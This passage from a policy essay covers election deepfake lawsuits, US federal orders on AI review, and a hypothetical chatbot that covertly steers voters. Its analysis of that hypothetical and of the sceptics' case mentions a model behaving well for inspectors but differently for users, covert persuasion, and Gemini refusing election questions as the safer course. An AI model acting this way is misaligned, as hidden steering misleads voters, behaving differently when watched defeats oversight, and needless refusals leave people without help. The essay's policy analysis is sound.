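There is no clear sign that officials have used the ban against critics, but a broader law, which its supporters call the "anti-fake news act", is more worrying. It took effect in July 2026. DW reports that it allows fines of up to 1 billion won and lets people demand rebuttals to editorials and opinion pieces. The US Supreme Court has rejected a similar right of reply against newspapers. Critics quoted by DW say the law's definitions are vague enough to threaten reporting on the government.

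### American deepfake laws in court

More than two dozen American states have laws on political deepfakes, and several have lost in court. California passed two in September 2024. One required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that Judge John Mendez struck it down in August 2025. He relied on Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. California has appealed, and the two sides filed briefs in January and March 2026, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by lawyers for the law's opponents.

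The other law let anyone who received a "materially deceptive" video about a candidate sue the person who made or republished it. Its challengers included Christopher Kohls, who makes parody videos of politicians. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, Mendez agreed that deepfakes can mislead voters and that the state has a compelling interest in preventing this. But he objected that the law punished only fakes that might harm a candidate or undermine confidence in the election result, so a flattering fake was legal. He also objected that it required only a likelihood of harm and allowed "almost anyone to act as a censorship czar".

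On 30 January 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park struck down a Hawaii law that made it a crime to distribute deceptive AI-generated advertisements in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate's prospects or "changing the voting behavior of voters". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reprints much of the ruling. Park found that speakers would have to guess at the risk, and that officials could enforce the law according to their own political views. A disclaimer would have made a video legal, but it had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text, which would have spoiled most humorous videos.

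Montana shows how such a law works in practice. A political committee sent out flyers with photographs of candidates, altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three of the candidates complained, and the state's Commissioner of Political Practices wrote to the committee, giving it a deadline to respond. *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, AI Challenge Watch's page on the case, records that the commissioner later said he would dismiss the complaints. The court thought the threat of enforcement was still real, and in September 2026 it barred enforcement against the committee and its treasurer, Dan Bartel, though the law still applies to everyone else in Montana. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that the ruling cleared the way for the advertisements they had planned for the general election.

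Minnesota's ban on political deepfakes, passed in 2023, is still enforceable. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that an appeals court refused to suspend it because the state legislator who asked had waited 16 months, not because the court found the ban constitutional. A separate free-speech challenge by X Corp., which owns the social network X, is on hold, according to FindLaw.

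These laws resemble the "false news" offences that Khan criticised, and the judges raised much the same objections as she did. Narrower rules have a better chance in court. Mendez suggested banning false statements about when, where and how to vote, or allowing only candidates actually harmed by a falsehood to sue. The legal scholar Jeff Kosseff told Belanger, a reporter, that states might be able to regulate deepfakes about how to vote. California's separate rule that candidates and committees disclose AI in their own advertisements was still law after the first ruling in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024).

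Prosecuting a specific act can also be hard. Before the New Hampshire primary of January 2024, voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them to save their votes for November. The FCC fined the consultant behind the calls, Steve Kramer, $6 million under existing telephone rules, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

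Both judges relied heavily on counter-speech. Experts for the states argued that deepfakes spread too fast for anyone to correct them, but the judges gave more weight to evidence that crowds of users can label false posts. Mendez mentioned Grok as a fact-checking tool, three months after the "white genocide" episode. His reasoning is sound for a public video, because anyone who sees it can reply, but not for a private conversation with a chatbot, where nobody else is present to add a correction.

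### The US government as customer and gatekeeper

The federal government has put pressure on AI companies in a different way, through its own purchasing. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. That condition is sensible because it targets concealment. But the order also lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to avoid, so its standard of neutrality depends partly on what the president dislikes.

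The 2025 order resembles what the Federal Radio Commission did in 1929, when it gave the worst frequencies to stations with a creed and treated commercial stations as neutral. The order is milder because a company can refuse a federal contract and stay in business. However, training a separate model for the government is expensive, so a condition in a federal contract may affect the model everyone else uses. A second order, in December 2025, sought to discourage state AI laws and asked Congress to override them (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

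The government's influence over when companies release models is closer to licensing. In June 2026 Trump signed an order setting up a "voluntary framework" for reviewing the most advanced models, mainly because people might use them for hacking. Just Security, a legal forum, points out that the order disclaims any licensing power, which the president could not have created without a statute. Within days the government had used export controls against Anthropic's newest models. The Brennan Center (2026) called the result a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare. OpenAI, under similar pressure, limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, PYMNTS reported.

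Officials reportedly completed the framework in August but did not publish it. Think tanks on the left and right both dispute that it is voluntary. The Center for American Progress argues that it is voluntary in name only, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it an involuntary system of preapproval. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes company-by-company interventions without clear rules.

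The Radio Act of 1927 looks rather good compared with this. It set a published, though vague, standard, and even John Brinkley, the goat-gland doctor, got a hearing and an appeal. An AI company can go to court over an export control, but it is hard to challenge an unpublished standard or an officially voluntary request.

Officials have justified these interventions on security grounds, and nothing public suggests that they objected to a model's opinions. The worry is that officials could later use such interventions for that purpose. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, imagines reviewers asking a company to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. It prefers the milder voluntary testing that Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted since 2024. Nixon's staff got changes from the networks without withdrawing any licences, and a company waiting to release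 a product worth billions has at least as much reason to cooperate.

### A chatbot that covertly steers voters

Suppose a company runs a general assistant in a country where 30 million people vote, and six million of them use it. A month before the election, the company secretly instructs the chatbot to mention one candidate's strengths and the other's weaknesses whenever a user raises the election, without saying anything false. If this changes the vote of one user in a hundred, which is about the central estimate for hidden persuasion, 60,000 people vote differently. If they all switch from one candidate to the other, the gap between the two changes by 120,000 votes, or 0.4 per cent of all votes cast, which would decide only a very close election.

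**Civil libertarians** would not punish the persuasion itself. Voting for a candidate is not lawless action, so the incitement test protects the speech, and a newspaper may slant its coverage in the same way. They would look for ordinary offences, such as a secret arrangement with the campaign that breaks election finance law, or fraud on customers if the company advertised the assistant as impartial. Whose speech this is remains unsettled, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a case about a teenager's suicide, declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech at all. The weakness of this view is that Brandeis's remedy, more speech, needs someone who can reply, and the other candidate does not know what the chatbot said.

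Defenders of broadcast regulation would treat the assistant as a station with six million listeners and require it to present both sides. Frieda Hennock objected in 1949 that the FCC had no means of monitoring every station. Monitoring a chatbot is easier in one respect, because a regulator can ask it the same question ten thousand times and count the answers. But someone still has to decide what a balanced answer is, and after the ABC case few people would want the FCC chairman to do it. Requiring the company to publish its standing instructions would avoid this problem, because officials would not have to judge the answers.

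Under **militant democracy**, the response depends on who benefits. The state has no reason to act if both candidates accept elections, but it should act early if one intends to abolish them or a foreign government is behind the instruction. Romania came close to this in December 2024, when its Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports alleged a coordinated TikTok campaign for the winner, Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned afterwards that courts should not annul an election on classified intelligence alone. With a shift as small as 0.4 per cent, a court would struggle to show that the chatbot had changed the result.

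Those who want the state to protect people from **controlling groups** would look at the user's relationship with the chatbot. Six million casual users can close the window, but someone who has confided in the same companion every night for two years is in a weaker position, particularly if it discourages her from discussing politics with her family. French law would not help her, because how she votes does her no serious harm. Japan's list of forbidden acts would be a better model. A law could forbid a company to conceal a sponsor, exploit romantic feelings for political ends, or discourage a user from consulting others, and investigators could tell from the logs whether it had.

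Supporters of **removal duties** have no post to take down, but they could require the company to assess the risk and to delete the secret instruction on an official order, with a right of appeal. A company facing large fines would likely also stop its chatbot from answering many questions about elections, as Google did with Gemini in 2024 because refusing was safer than making a mistake. Voters would then lose help in understanding a long ballot.

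The earlier record best supports a rule requiring companies to disclose political instructions and sponsors. Such a rule restricts no opinion, a legislature can define it narrowly, and a court can check compliance against documents. It would also deter this owner more than most, because the plan works only while it is secret.

### The case that the old tools fail

Sceptics say that each earlier tool of regulation depended on a feature that AI persuasion lacks. Licensing needed scarce frequencies, removal needed a copy of the message, and counter-speech needed an audience that had seen the same message. Disclosure needs an honest speaker, and an owner who hides a model's instructions from users will also hide them from a regulator. A model can behave well for an inspector and differently for a user whose history it has stored. Anyone can also download a capable model and run it without involving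 a company, keeping a log or giving an address. The sceptics conclude that the state must control models before anyone releases them.

The concern about secrecy is partly right, but most corporate wrongdoing is secret too, and investigators uncover it through documents, employees and penalties for lying. A chatbot's instructions are written down, and several people usually know about them. In the Grok case, users noticed within hours, and the company then published the chatbot's instructions. A subtler owner might have gone unnoticed for longer, but the experiment with hidden persuasion suggests that subtler persuasion has a much smaller effect.

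Freely available models are harder to control, and the sceptics have a stronger case here, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. But a downloaded model has no audience, so anyone who wants to steer millions of voters has to put it in a service that millions use, or send its messages through platforms and telephone networks that already have legal duties. Control before release would also cover downloaded models, but only by giving officials power over every developer, most of whom have no interest in elections. The unpublished American framework suggests how officials might use that power.
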